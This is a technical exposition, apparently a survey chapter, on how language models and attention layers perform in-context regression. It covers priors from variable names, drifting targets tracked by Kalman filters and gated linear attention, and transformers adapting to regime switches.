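Real prompts contain words as well as numbers. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B on 20 scientific datasets, with and without the variable names. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

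With five examples and the correct column names, the median $R^2$ was 0.35, compared with −0.08 for the best conventional methods. Removing the names lowered it by 0.34, to about zero. With 100 examples, the names made a difference of only 0.04. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit, so the models used the meaning of each column's name, not just the general topic.

The condition without names tests the model claim more cleanly. In that condition, the language models kept up with conventional methods at five or ten examples, but from 25 examples on they fell behind TabPFN, a network trained on synthetic tables to predict from examples in its context. Training specifically for in-context regression evidently still gives an advantage when a model has only the numbers. Letting the language models reason at length before answering did not substantially improve accuracy.

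In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues built tasks in which the examples could not determine the answer. For instance, the deflection of a beam with width $b$ and depth $h$ is proportional to $1/(bh^3)$. If every example has $b=h$, the examples fit $1/(b^3h)$ equally well. For $b=1$ and $h=2$ the two formulas give 1/8 and 1/2, so the prediction shows which variable the model treats as the width and which as the depth. A score of 1 means the model follows the correct formula, −1 the swapped one, and 0 neither.

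With the correct names, the median scores for the different types of formula ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across 25 such tasks. Swapping the names made the typical score negative. With neutral labels, the median was 0. Minimum-norm least squares would also score 0 in a linear task of this kind, because it treats two indistinguishable inputs alike. No regression on the numbers alone could reproduce the scores obtained with names.

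### Altered labels

If a model fits the examples in its prompt, false examples should change its answers. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues reported that prompts improved performance even when the examples had random labels. A regression of random labels on inputs would be useless, so the examples must have helped in some other way, for instance by showing which task and format the prompt called for. In 2023, researchers reported that large and small models respond differently to wrong labels.

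Newer experiments show that false examples do matter. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) gave Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B a simple arithmetic problem together with worked examples. Wrong examples made both models less accurate, while correct ones did not always help. One would expect this asymmetry from a model that has already learned arithmetic, because correct examples add little to what it has learned and wrong ones conflict with it.

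Ma and colleagues measured the conflict on newer models by replacing examples with ones that followed the swapped formula. When all five examples were replaced and the variables had neutral labels, the score fell to −0.86. With the original names, it fell only from 0.89 to −0.24. The models followed the false examples, but less closely when the variables kept their original names.

Ridge regression offers a simple picture of this if the penalty pulls towards the slope $w_0$ that the names suggest, instead of towards zero:

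$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-wx_i)^2+\lambda(w-w_0)^2.$$

For inputs of size 1, the estimate gives $w_0$ a weight of $\lambda/(k+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=5$, this weight is one half after five examples and one fifth after 20. Ma and colleagues found a similar decline when they used 20 examples and increased the number that contradicted the names.

One fixed ridge penalty could not describe all the cases, because the strength of the prior differed greatly between models and also depended on the task. In the five-example experiment, the prior's average weight was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a task about the shear strength of soil, the typical prediction followed the names even when every example contradicted them.

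Ma and colleagues interpret the results as Bayesian updating, with the names providing the prior. They fitted a Bayesian model to prompts with up to five contradicting examples out of 20, then predicted the weight of the prior for 8, 12, 16 and 20 contradicting examples. The correlation between predicted and observed weights was between 0.87 and 0.997 for all models except DeepSeek-V3.2. A high correlation is easy to get here, because any two steadily falling curves with four points will correlate strongly. When they fitted the Bayesian model to all the data, a statistical test did not reject it for any language model. The test may not detect large departures from the Bayesian model, since it did not reject the fit even for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose scores the earlier fit had missed by 0.40 on average.

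Ma and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect fit would describe only behaviour. In transformers trained only on regression, researchers have followed the prediction from layer to layer and recovered the weight vector from the activations. To do the same for a current language model, researchers would have to find where the model combines the meaning of a variable's name with the numbers in the examples.

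## When the target drifts

Least squares with equal weights suits a context where one function produced all the pairs. If the function changes a little at every step, an old pair still helps average out noise, but it came from a function that no longer applies.

### The trade-off for a single number

Suppose a layer has to track one number $w_t$, which takes a random step $e_t$ of variance $q$ at every position. The layer observes it with noise $n_t$ of variance $r$:

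$$w_t=w_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad y_t=w_t+n_t.$$

In terms of keys and values, every key is 1 and the value is $y_t$. A forgetting factor $F$ gives each observation $F$ times the weight of the next newer one. In a long context, the estimate is

$$\hat w_t=(1-F)\sum_{j\ge0}F^j\,y_{t-j},$$

where $1-F$ makes the weights add up to 1.

The expected squared error has two parts. The noise in each observation enters with that observation's weight, which contributes

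$$r(1-F)^2(1+F^2+F^4+\dots)=r\,\frac{1-F}{1+F}.$$

The second part comes from steps that the older observations missed. Only the newest observation includes the latest step, so the estimate misses a fraction $F$ of that step. It misses $F^2$ of the step before, and so on, which contributes

$$q(F^2+F^4+\dots)=\frac{qF^2}{1-F^2}.$$

The table gives both parts for $r=1$ and $q=0.01$. For an equally weighted average of the last $n$ observations, the same reasoning gives $r/n$ for the noise and $q(n-1)(2n-1)/(6n)$ for the drift.

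| Weighting | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F=0.5$ | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.337 |
| $F=0.905$ (the best value) | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| $F=0.99$ | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.498 |
| Equal, last 17 observations | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Equal, last 200 observations | 0.005 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| Equal, last 1,000 observations | 0.001 | 3.328 | 3.329 |

With equal weights, a longer context eventually makes the estimate worse. Beyond 300 observations, the average is less accurate than the latest observation alone, which has an error of 1. The best $F$ depends only on $q/r$ and is close to $1-\sqrt{q/r}$ when drift is slow. The useful memory is therefore roughly $\sqrt{r/q}$ observations, or about 10 here.

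### Forgetting inside a layer

The decay in gated linear attention and state-space models gives pairs exactly these geometric weights, but the layer still doesn't account for correlations between keys. In the one-number example, this omission only makes the output about 10.5 times too large, which a fixed rescaling can correct. With many different keys, it reduces accuracy.

Wang and colleagues point out that the weights don't change the exact solution when there are fewer pairs than key dimensions and the keys are linearly independent. The solver can then fit every pair exactly, which leaves no errors to trade off between pairs. Decayed linear attention still shrinks the contribution of old pairs in this case.

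The delta rule has no decay term but still favours recent pairs. If the same key of length 1 keeps returning, its update becomes

$$M_t k=(1-\beta)\,M_{t-1}k+\beta v_t,$$

which is the exponential average above with $F=1-\beta$. A DeltaNet layer with $\beta=0.095$ would be the best exponential tracker in the example. With $\beta=1$, which is ideal for storing a noiseless pair, it would copy the latest observation and have an error of 1.

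This forgetting is selective, because a new pair with an orthogonal key leaves the old pair untouched. This is sensible for a random walk, because a key's last value, however old, is still the best guess until a newer one arrives.

Softmax attention weights pairs by similarity, not age. If one key occurs 200 times and neither keys nor queries carry information about position, softmax attention computes the equal average, which has an error of 0.67. Storing every pair helps here only if the layer can also distinguish recent pairs from older ones.

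### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter (1960) is the optimal method for this kind of drift. It keeps an estimate of the target and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. When the target is a single number and the uncertainty is $p$, each step works as follows.

1. Add $q$ to $p$, because the target may have moved.
2. Compute the gain, $K=p/(p+r)$.
3. Move the estimate by $K$ times the difference between the observation and the old estimate.
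4. Reduce $p$ to $Kr$.

If nothing is known at the start, the gain in the example is 1 for the first observation, then 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, and it settles at 0.095. In the long run, the filter is therefore the exponential average with the best forgetting factor. Without drift, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives the equal average.

For a linear map from keys to values, the uncertainty becomes a matrix $P_t$. If every entry of the true map takes independent steps of variance $q$, the filter computes

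$$\bar P_t=P_{t-1}+qI,\qquad u_t=\bar P_tk_t,\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{r+k_t^\top u_t},$$

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+g_t\,(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)\,u_t^\top,\qquad P_t=\bar P_t-g_t\,u_tu_t^\top.$$

Setting $q=0$ and $r=1$ gives the form of recursive least squares from an earlier section. Allowing for drift adds only the term $qI$, which keeps the uncertainty from shrinking to zero so that the layer can keep learning.

The update also reduces to the delta rule, with $\beta=\rho/(r+\rho)$, if $\bar P_t$ is a multiple $\rho$ of the identity and the key has length 1. *Voltic* (Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray, 2026) and *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) both derive this connection. But after one update, the uncertainty is no longer the same in every direction. With $\rho=r=1$, observing a pair halves the uncertainty in the direction of its key and leaves it at 1 in every other direction. A delta-rule layer doesn't track this uncertainty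 and computes $\beta_t$ from the current token, so Hejabi and colleagues describe the correspondence as one of form.

They also stress that drift and noise require opposite changes to the gain. In the one-number example, four times as much drift raises the best gain from 0.095 to 0.181, while four times as much noise lowers it to 0.049. Both changes roughly double the error, to 0.18 and 0.20, so the size of the error alone can't determine whether a layer should write more strongly or more weakly.

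### What a fixed forgetting factor loses

When the target is a single number and $q$ and $r$ are constant, a fixed forgetting factor is optimal in the long run. It cannot adjust when an observation is unusually noisy or when the target starts to move faster. It has a further weakness with several keys, because recursive least squares with a forgetting factor divides the uncertainty by $F$ at each step, whereas the Kalman filter adds $q$.

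Suppose a layer has seen the key (0, 1) many times and then sees only (1, 0) for 100 steps. The Kalman filter's uncertainty in the direction of (0, 1) rises from 0.095 to about 1.1. When that key returns with a new noisy value, the filter gives the new value a weight of 0.52 and the old estimate a weight of 0.48. With $F=0.905$, the layer behaves as if the uncertainty had grown to about 2,000. It replaces the old estimate almost entirely, and its expected error is 1, compared with 0.52 for the filter.

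### Gated linear attention on drifting functions

Qin and colleagues analyse what one layer of gated linear attention learns when the functions in its training prompts drift. The outputs are $y_i=w_i^\top x_i$, without noise, and the weights follow a first-order autoregressive process:

$$w_i=a\,w_{i-1}+e_i.$$

This is a random walk when $a=1$, but when $a<1$ the old weights fade, so the variance of the weights stays bounded. The layer multiplies its memory by the same factor $F$ at every position. Qin and colleagues call the resulting recency bias learnable, but their theorems assume that $F$ is fixed and only the other weights are trained.

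They prove that for $a<1$, gradient flow from suitable small initial weights reaches a global minimum of the training loss. The trained layer then predicts

$$\hat y=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}F^{\,n+1-i}\,y_i\,x_i\Big)^{\!\top}B\,x_{\text{query}},$$

where $B$ is a fixed matrix that depends on the drift, on $F$ and on the covariance of the inputs. Without drift or decay, this becomes the earlier result of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. The layer still takes one preconditioned gradient step, now on a weighted least-squares problem.

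For inputs with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, the training error is

$$d\left(S_4-\frac{S_1^2}{(d+2)S_2+S_3}\right).$$

$S_4$ is the variance of each weight at the query, so $dS_4$ is the error of always answering zero. The fraction is how much the layer reduces that error by using the examples. $S_1$ adds up the covariances between past weights and the current one, discounted by $F$, while $S_2$ and $S_3$ measure how much the estimate fluctuates. In plain linear attention, $F=1$. If $a<1$, $S_1$ then stays bounded but $S_2$ grows with every example, so as the context gets longer the layer ends up no better than always answering zero.

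The size of the effect is easiest to see with numbers. Qin and colleagues mostly used 10 dimensions, 100 examples, steps of variance 0.01 and initial weights of variance 1. For $a=0.95$, the formula gives these errors:

| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answering zero | 1.03 |
| Plain linear attention, $F=1$ | 0.98 |
| Gated linear attention, $F=0.95$ | 0.72 |
| Gated linear attention, $F=0.90$ (about the best) | 0.67 |
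| Kalman filter that is given the drift model | at most 0.53 |

The last row is a bound. It holds because, in 10 dimensions, each noiseless example removes on average at least a tenth of the remaining uncertainty. Plain linear attention does poorly partly because of the starting variance. The earliest weights are about three times as large as the later ones, so the most outdated examples also have the largest outputs.

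Gating helps a lot, but it still does clearly worse than the Kalman filter. The best factor is not equal to $a$. Qin and colleagues find that $F=a$ is best in two approximations for high-dimensional inputs, but warn that it need not be best in general.

### Gating as weighting

A more general result explains where the value 0.90 comes from. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, let every example in the prompt have its own weight vector, correlated to any degree with the others and with the one at the query. They show that one layer of gated linear attention can take one gradient step in which each example has its own weight, and they derive the best weights. For independent inputs of variance 1 and output noise of variance $\sigma^2$, these are

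$$\omega=\big(R+(d+\sigma^2+1)I\big)^{-1}c,$$

where $c$ lists the correlations of the examples' functions with the query's function, and $R$ the correlations among the examples' functions. Qin and colleagues describe this analysis as limited to stationary regression. However, correlations of $a$ to the power of the distance between two positions give their autoregressive process, once it has settled down.

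The term $d+\sigma^2+1$ acts as observation noise, and most of it remains even if the outputs are noiseless. The product $y_ix_i$, which linear attention stores, estimates each weight correctly on average, but the other inputs add noise to the estimate. The variance of this noise is $d+1$ times a weight's variance, or 11 times in ten dimensions. A layer that ignores the correlations between inputs has to treat clean data as very noisy, so it needs to average over more examples than the Kalman filter does, and the older ones are out of date.

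With an effective noise of 11 and $a=0.95$, the optimal weights in a long context shrink with age, each being 0.896 times the one a step more recent. This matches the best single factor in the table, so no other way of weighting the examples would have improved the layer. It could do better only by also correcting for correlations. In very high dimensions, the noise term dominates the formula, the weights become proportional to $c$, and the best factor approaches $a$, as Qin and colleagues found.

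Gates between 0 and 1 cannot give an older example more weight than a newer one, because an example's weight is the product of all the gates that come after it. Suppose the functions behind an old and a new example are unrelated to each other, and their correlations with the query's function are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The old example should then count nine times as much, but a single gate can at best weight them equally. This problem does not arise under drift, because correlation with the query's function falls with age.

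Li and colleagues also trained layers on prompts made of blocks, each with its own function. Training did worse when nothing marked the boundaries, because a data-dependent gate needs evidence about relevance in the token that controls it, and the random inputs and outputs did not show where a block ended. With special tokens between blocks, the layer could reach the optimal error when later blocks were more relevant.

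### Experiments with gated linear attention

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a factor below 1 gave the lowest training and test errors, and ordinary random starting weights worked as well as the special ones in the proof. They also report lower errors than those of two classical filters, least mean squares (the delta rule) and recursive least squares with forgetting, which had errors of 1.01 and 0.89 at $a=0.95$.

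The comparison is weak because the filters used the same step size (0.01) and forgetting factor (0.98) for every rate of drift. An error of 1.01 is barely below that of always answering zero. At $a=0.85$, recursive least squares had an error of 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.36 from always answering zero. The layer that did better was fitted to the drift, while the filters were not, and the bound for the Kalman filter rules out a general advantage for gated linear attention.

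Adding layers lowered the error further at $a=0.95$. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track changes at different speeds. But extra layers can also take more gradient steps, which would reduce the error caused by correlated inputs even if all layers had the same memory length. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

They then replaced the softmax attention in GPT-2 with linear or gated linear attention and fine-tuned both versions for 1,000 steps on film-review sentiment, with 20 labelled examples per prompt. Gated attention with $F=0.9$ was more accurate and more confident than linear attention, and it also did better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute this to non-stationarity in real data.

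The task itself does not drift, though, since reviews are judged positive by the same standard in the first example as in the last. If the factor applies at every token, as in their formula, a token 50 positions back has 0.5% of the newest token's weight in a single layer. The gain could come from focusing on nearby words, or from keeping old pairs from interfering with new ones.

### Gated KalmaNet

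Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, start from the Kalman filter and make it practical for language models. Like MesaNet, their layer keeps two decayed sums and solves a ridge regression for each query:

$$H_t=F_tH_{t-1}+k_tk_t^\top,\qquad U_t=F_tU_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,$$

$$y_t=U_t(H_t+\lambda_tI)^{-1}q_t.$$

The main differences from MesaNet are in numerical stability. Training usually runs in a 16-bit format with a rounding error of about 0.7%, and solving a linear system can multiply that error by the system's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Peng and colleagues point to condition numbers of up to 500 in MesaNet, which give a worst-case error of 350%, and report that its public code failed to train in several of their settings.

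They address this by letting the penalty grow with the memory. With $\lambda_t=c\lVert H_t\rVert_F$, the condition number cannot exceed $(c+1)/c$, which is 11 for $c=0.1$. They also replace conjugate gradients with Chebyshev iteration, an accelerated form of gradient descent with step sizes set in advance, which they found more accurate in low precision. But limiting the condition number also restricts how far the layer can strengthen weak key directions relative to strong ones, and for a very large $c$ the layer becomes gated linear attention up to a scale factor.

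Despite its name, Gated KalmaNet does not model drift as the Kalman filter does. Peng and colleagues assume a steady state so that the layer can be trained in parallel, and Hejabi and colleagues classify both this layer and MesaNet as assuming a static target. Gated KalmaNet favors recent tokens through the factor $F_t$, which can vary from token to token but applies equally to all directions. In the earlier example with (0, 1) unseen for 100 steps, the layer would return about 0.05% of the stored value with a constant factor of 0.905 and $c=0.1$, while the Kalman filter for a random walk would return all of it.

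The layer had the best recall among the recurrent layers tested on the associative recall task from earlier sections. It outperformed Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on short language tasks, and beat layers like these by at least 10% in relative terms at answering questions from texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet also forget, so forgetting alone cannot explain the advantage. The results are better evidence for the value of solving the regression accurately than for any particular model of drift.

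Later work added a learned weight $\beta_t$ for each new pair in both sums. Peng and colleagues now recommend this version because it improves results on long contexts, more so as they get longer. The weight corresponds to $1/r$ in the Kalman filter and lets the layer treat some pairs as less reliable, which decay alone cannot do.

### Separate estimates of drift and noise

*Voltic* comes closer to the original filter. For each token, the network outputs a drift variance for every key coordinate and a noise variance. The full matrix $P_t$ would have to be updated token by token, so one version of the layer keeps only its diagonal, and another tracks correlations exactly for four tokens before discarding them. Hejabi and colleagues tested the two versions on recall tasks with changing associations, corrupted observations, or both. The layer outperformed all the alternatives. In language models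 with 45 million parameters, it also had the highest average on eight reasoning tasks and retrieved facts better than gated layers in contexts longer than those seen in training.

Even this layer cannot use its own errors to detect drift. A statistician who kept making large errors in one direction would conclude that the target was moving. In *Voltic*, the variances depend only on the input, because letting them depend on the memory's errors would prevent parallel training. The rest of the network therefore has to detect possible changes from the tokens.

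### Transformers and the Kalman filter

A transformer has no built-in decay or uncertainty matrix, so it is less obvious that it can track a drifting function. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, prove that one softmax attention layer can approximate the Kalman filter for a known linear system arbitrarily closely at every time step. The layer receives its own past estimates along with the observations. It computes the estimate that the filter's update would produce at each past position, then averages these estimates, giving more weight to those close to the newest estimate.

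With sharp enough attention weights, the average is almost equal to the newest estimate. The construction stores the filter's update in the trained weights and uses attention mainly to select the latest result. Its single constant gain works because the system is observed in the same way at every step. In a regression prompt, the input changes with every example, so the right gain does too. Goel and Bartlett leave open what a transformer learns from data.

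Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, tested this by training a 32-layer transformer. Their prompts extend Garg's experiment. The output is still a linear function of the input plus noise, but after each example the weight vector is multiplied by a matrix and shifted by a random step. If the weights stayed fixed, the task would be ordinary linear regression. They drew the training systems at random, with eight weights and up to 40 examples each, and included the matrix and the noise variances in the prompt.

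As the number of examples grew, the transformer's predictions approached those of the Kalman filter and moved away from those of least squares and ridge regression. Leaving out the noise variances made little difference. On a nonlinear system, small transformers behaved more like ridge regression or gradient descent, and larger ones behaved more like filters designed for such systems.

Leaving out the matrix as well made the task much harder. With eight weights, the transformer did about as well as simple gradient descent, but with two weights it again approached the Kalman filter. This is expected because the matrix has 64 entries for eight weights and only four for two. Forty noisy numbers cannot determine 64 entries, so no method could have matched a Kalman filter that was given the matrix in the eight-weight case.

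Akram and Vikalo also show that transformer layers can carry out every operation in the filter. But the trained network probably doesn't run the filter this way, because processing the examples one after another would take at least one layer per example, and the network had 32 layers for up to 40 examples. It may combine many examples at once, as deep transformers seem to do in regression without drift.

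### Whether drift contradicts the regression view

These results contradict the regression view only when it weights all pairs equally. The general objective of Wang and colleagues gives each pair its own weight, so it already allows for forgetting. When the target is a single number with constant drift and noise, geometric weights exactly reproduce the long-run Kalman filter.

With several key directions, the Kalman filter goes slightly beyond that objective. Two old pairs with the same key both miss the same recent steps, so their errors are related and the second pair adds less information than its age suggests. Separate weights for individual pairs cannot generally express this. The filter does solve a regression, but one that fits a different map at every position and penalises changes between neighbours:

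$$\min_{M_1,\dots,M_t}\;\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-M_ik_i\rVert^2+\frac1q\sum_{i=2}^{t}\lVert M_i-M_{i-1}\rVert_F^2.$$

The layer uses only the last map, $M_t$. As $q$ approaches zero, the penalty forces all the maps to be equal, and the problem reduces to ordinary least squares.

Because the weights can take almost any form, a layer that forgets is only weak evidence for the regression view. The regression view also predicts, more specifically, that the best forgetting factor depends on the ratio of drift to noise, and the synthetic experiments agree. Drift and noise are harder to identify in language. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) interprets both as stand-ins for whatever the model leaves out, such as missing context or a change of subject. A language model may also learn to forget because its memory is too small, as the earlier tests with essays as filler suggest. A learned decay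 is therefore not enough to conclude that the function from keys to values is drifting.

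## When the target switches

Suppose all inputs are 1 or −1, the first twelve pairs follow $y=x$ without noise, and the next four follow $y=-x$. Least squares on all sixteen pairs gives a slope of 0.5, which matches neither function and has the wrong sign for the next query. A forgetting factor of 0.8 brings the slope to about −0.21. A learner that detects the switch and discards the first twelve pairs gets the correct slope of −1.

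Stronger forgetting would help here, since a factor of 0.5 gives −0.88. But if the labels were noisy, it would reduce accuracy whenever the target hadn't switched. Steady drift needs roughly the same amount of forgetting at every step. When the target switches, though, any fixed factor is a compromise, because the model should forget nothing for a long time and then everything at once.

The switch is easy to find in this example. Fitting one slope to the first twelve pairs and another to the rest leaves no error. Dividing the sequence one pair earlier leaves a total squared error of 3.2, dividing it one pair later leaves 3.7, and fitting a single slope to the whole sequence leaves 12.

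### Switches that also change the inputs

Wang and colleagues tested how several layers respond to a sudden change, without training any weights. Their keys have 64 dimensions. For the first quarter of a 256-step sequence, each key is 0.9 times the previous key plus noise, and after that the factor is 0.999. The value for each key is the next key, scaled to length 1, so the task resembles next-token prediction. Recursive least squares with equal weights kept a high error after the switch. Softmax attention adapted quickly, and its local linear version did even better. According to Wang and colleagues, the early keys get little weight because they are unlike the later ones.

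The keys differ because a factor of 0.999 lets the noise accumulate. By the end of the sequence, a typical key is more than five times as long as it was before the switch. The comparison is not entirely fair to least squares, because the switch comes at step 64, when the number of pairs reaches the number of key dimensions. Least squares is most sensitive to noise at that point, so it would probably have had a large error there even without a switch.

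Zuo and colleagues ran a similar test of local linear attention. They divided sequences of 1,024 pairs into equal segments, each with its own random linear map from keys to values. Least squares with equal weights was the most accurate method in the first segment. After the first switch, local linear attention did better. Within each segment, it kept improving with more pairs, but softmax attention did not. The advantage of local linear attention grew with the dimension of the keys.

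Here the inputs also change along with the function. Each segment has its own combination of signs for the first few coordinates of its keys, so keys from different segments never occupy the same region. A single piecewise linear function could therefore have produced the whole sequence without the target switching.

It is unclear how much this separation helps. With two segments in 64 dimensions, the keys differ systematically only in the sign of one coordinate. Zuo and colleagues also point out that the queries in this test exactly match stored keys, which favours local methods. They gave the least-squares layer no forgetting factor, unlike the MesaNet layer it represents, because they excluded anything that needs training to adapt.

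They also trained two-layer models on such data, and local linear attention again had the lowest error, particularly with short segments. But they shuffled the pairs in that experiment, so the order carried no information and favouring recent pairs could not help the layers with forgetting.

Similarity to the query cannot separate the two functions if the inputs look the same before and after the switch. In the opening example, if half of the inputs in each part are 1, a local average for the query 1 includes six matching pairs with the value 1 and two with the value −1. It returns 0.5, the same as the pooled fit. A narrower kernel makes no difference because all eight keys match the query exactly. To do better, a model has to use the order of the pairs or the labels.

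### Averaging over possible switch points

When the labels are noisy, they reveal a switch only gradually. The Bayesian solution considers every position at which the switch could have happened and weights each one by how well it explains the labels so far:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_k\alpha_k\,m_k(x_t),\qquad \alpha_k\propto p(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\mid\text{switch after pair }k).$$

Here $m_k$ is the ridge regression fitted only to the pairs after the $k$-th, or to all pairs if the switch has not happened yet. The formula assumes all candidate positions are equally likely beforehand.

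The table applies this to the opening example. The calculation assumes that the slopes and the label noise each have variance 1, and that the switch can come after any pair from the 10th to the 20th. The last column shows ridge regression on the new pairs only.

| New pairs seen | Least squares on all pairs | Forgetting factor 0.8 | Average over switch points | Switch point known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
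| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.01 | −0.53 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.68 | −0.80 |

The average starts at 0.80 partly because of the ridge penalty and partly because a switch may already have happened. After four new pairs, the true switch point has 60% of the weight. Adaptation is faster when the assumed noise is smaller. With a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 1, one contradictory pair moves the slope to −0.75, because noise that small is unlikely to produce so large a contradiction.

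Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, tested whether transformers learn to predict like this. They trained GPT-2-type networks on prompts of 30 pairs in which one linear function replaced another. The switch came at a random position between 10 and 20 in training but always at 12 in testing, so a model could not do well just by treating the middle as the switch point.

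They used the position codes to give four versions of the network different amounts of information about the switch. The first received none, and the second received only the range in which the switch would fall. The third received the exact position from the start, and the fourth received it only after the switch. The first two versions were equivalent, because the range was the same in all training prompts and the first network could learn it.

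Shortly before the switch, the network with advance notice was the most accurate, since the others already had to allow for a possible change. All the errors rose at the first pair after the switch. The error of the network with advance notice rose only to about the level of a model with no examples. The other three still relied on the old function, and their errors were almost ten times as high. One step later, the network that received the switch's position afterwards had caught up with the one that had advance notice. The remaining two needed several more pairs to catch up.

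It is not clear why the spike was so large. If the old and new weights are independent and equally large on average, as in Dudley and colleagues' theory, a model that predicts with exactly the old weights has only twice the expected squared error of one that always predicts zero.

The network with advance notice closely matched ridge regression on the pairs from the current function. The network that received only the range closely matched the average over switch points. Dudley and colleagues found the same pattern for trajectories of 40 states in which one linear dynamical system replaced another. As with ridge regression on ordinary prompts, these matches do not show how the networks arrive at their answers.

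In another experiment, the new weights were the old ones with their signs reversed, plus a little noise, so $w_2=-w_1+\varepsilon$. Discarding the old pairs would then throw away information about $w_2$. Suppose the old pairs give an estimate of 2 for a one-dimensional $w_1$, with a variance of 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.01. Before any new pair arrives, the estimate of $w_2$ is already −2, with a variance of 0.11. If one new pair with noise variance 0.25 gives an estimate of −1.5, the combined estimate is −1.85. A learner that discarded the old pairs and started from zero with variance 1 would estimate −1.2. The transformer with advance notice matched a ridge regression that reuses the old pairs in this way.

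Dudley and colleagues also tried position codes on real data. They used TabPFN, the network described earlier that was trained on synthetic tables, to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy. Adding a column with the distance to the policy change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. All versions also had a column with the expected direction of the change, so the experiment shows that the model can use a switch it is told about, but not that it can detect one on its own.

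### A transformer that computes the average

Dudley and colleagues prove that a four-layer transformer can approximate the average over switch points as closely as desired.

1. In the first layer, an attention head with zero query and key matrices weights all positions equally and so computes running averages of $x_ix_i^\top$, $x_iy_i$ and $y_i^2$. The feedforward part multiplies them by the position number to get running sums.
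2. In the second layer, the query token uses one attention head per candidate switch point to look up the running sums at that point. Subtracting them from the latest sums leaves the sums for the pairs after the candidate.
3. The feedforward parts of the last two layers compute each candidate's ridge prediction and the probability of the labels. They turn these probabilities into weights and add up the weighted predictions.

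In the opening example, the running sum of $x_iy_i$ is 12 after the twelfth pair and 8 after the sixteenth. Dividing the difference of −4 by the four pairs gives the new slope of −1.

A model can be smaller when more is known about where the switch falls. If there are eleven possible positions, the second layer needs twelve heads, one for each position and one for the latest sums, but a single head is enough when the position is known. The width of the token vectors also grows with the number of possible positions and with the square of the input dimension.

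The construction needs two repairs. First, the formula for a candidate's probability should include the labels before the candidate as well as those after it. The earlier terms do not cancel, as the construction assumes they do, because each candidate puts different pairs before the switch. In the opening example, a switch after the 14th pair fits the last two labels perfectly, and only the poor fit to the first fourteen counts against it. Second, the candidates all lie in the past, so the network needs one more for a switch that has not happened yet. Both repairs are easy, since the second layer has already looked up the sums before each candidate.

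The proof covers one switch between linear functions, and it shows only that suitable network weights exist. The construction also assumes that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are unrelated, so it doesn't account for the network that learned to exploit $w_2=-w_1+\varepsilon$.

### Regression with weights that depend on the labels

For any single switch point, the prediction is ordinary ridge regression. The average over switch points is harder to classify because its weights $\alpha_k$ depend on the values. In least squares, linear attention, the delta rule and softmax attention, the influence of a pair depends only on keys, queries and positions, so doubling all the values while these stay fixed doubles the output. In the average over switch points, doubling the values also enlarges the contradictions between them, which shifts the weights, so the output need not double.

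Wang and colleagues' general objective can accommodate this, since it allows any weight for each pair. But it doesn't specify how to choose the weights, which is the difficult part here. Saying that the model performs weighted regression explains little about its answers unless we add that each pair's weight depends on how well competing fits match the labels.

One can also treat the whole procedure as change-point regression, which uses a larger class of functions that depend on position as well as input and have one break. In that sense, Dudley and colleagues' results support the claim that a trained model predicts like a known regression method.

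They are weaker evidence for the claim about layers. A softmax attention layer computes its weights from keys and queries, so the prompt's labels can affect the weights only if the keys or queries already include them. In a deep network, earlier layers can add the labels to the keys or queries.

The case $w_2=-w_1+\varepsilon$ departs further from weighted regression. In the opening example, reversing the signs of the first twelve labels would make all sixteen pairs agree on a slope of −1. Reweighting cannot do this, because a positive weight on an old pair always pulls the slope towards 1. The model has to transform the old values, so it fits different pairs from the ones in the prompt.

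### Transformers that never trained on a switch

Dudley's networks learned to handle switches by training on prompts that contained them. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with Garg's 12-layer architecture, trained only on prompts with a single function. Each input had two variables. Some functions were linear in the inputs and others were linear in their squares. The inputs always came from the same Gaussian distribution, so they gave no hint of a switch.

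Each test began with up to 20 linear examples, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic query. The error rose with the number of linear examples and fell with the number of quadratic ones, though each additional quadratic example helped less. Without any linear examples, the error was almost zero after more than two quadratic ones. The pattern was similar when the quadratic examples came first.

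Rød and colleagues call this stickiness, but least squares with equal weights on all examples would show the same pattern. For Gaussian inputs, a linear function is uncorrelated with the squares of the inputs, so if we fit only quadratic terms to $n_l$ linear and $n_q$ quadratic examples, the estimated coefficients average about $n_q/(n_l+n_q)$ times the correct ones. With ten of each, they are about half the correct size, which leaves about 25% of the error of always answering zero. With 20 linear and ten quadratic examples, about 44% remains. Rød and colleagues did not include this baseline and list it as future work, so it is unclear whether their transformers adapt more slowly or more quickly than least squares.

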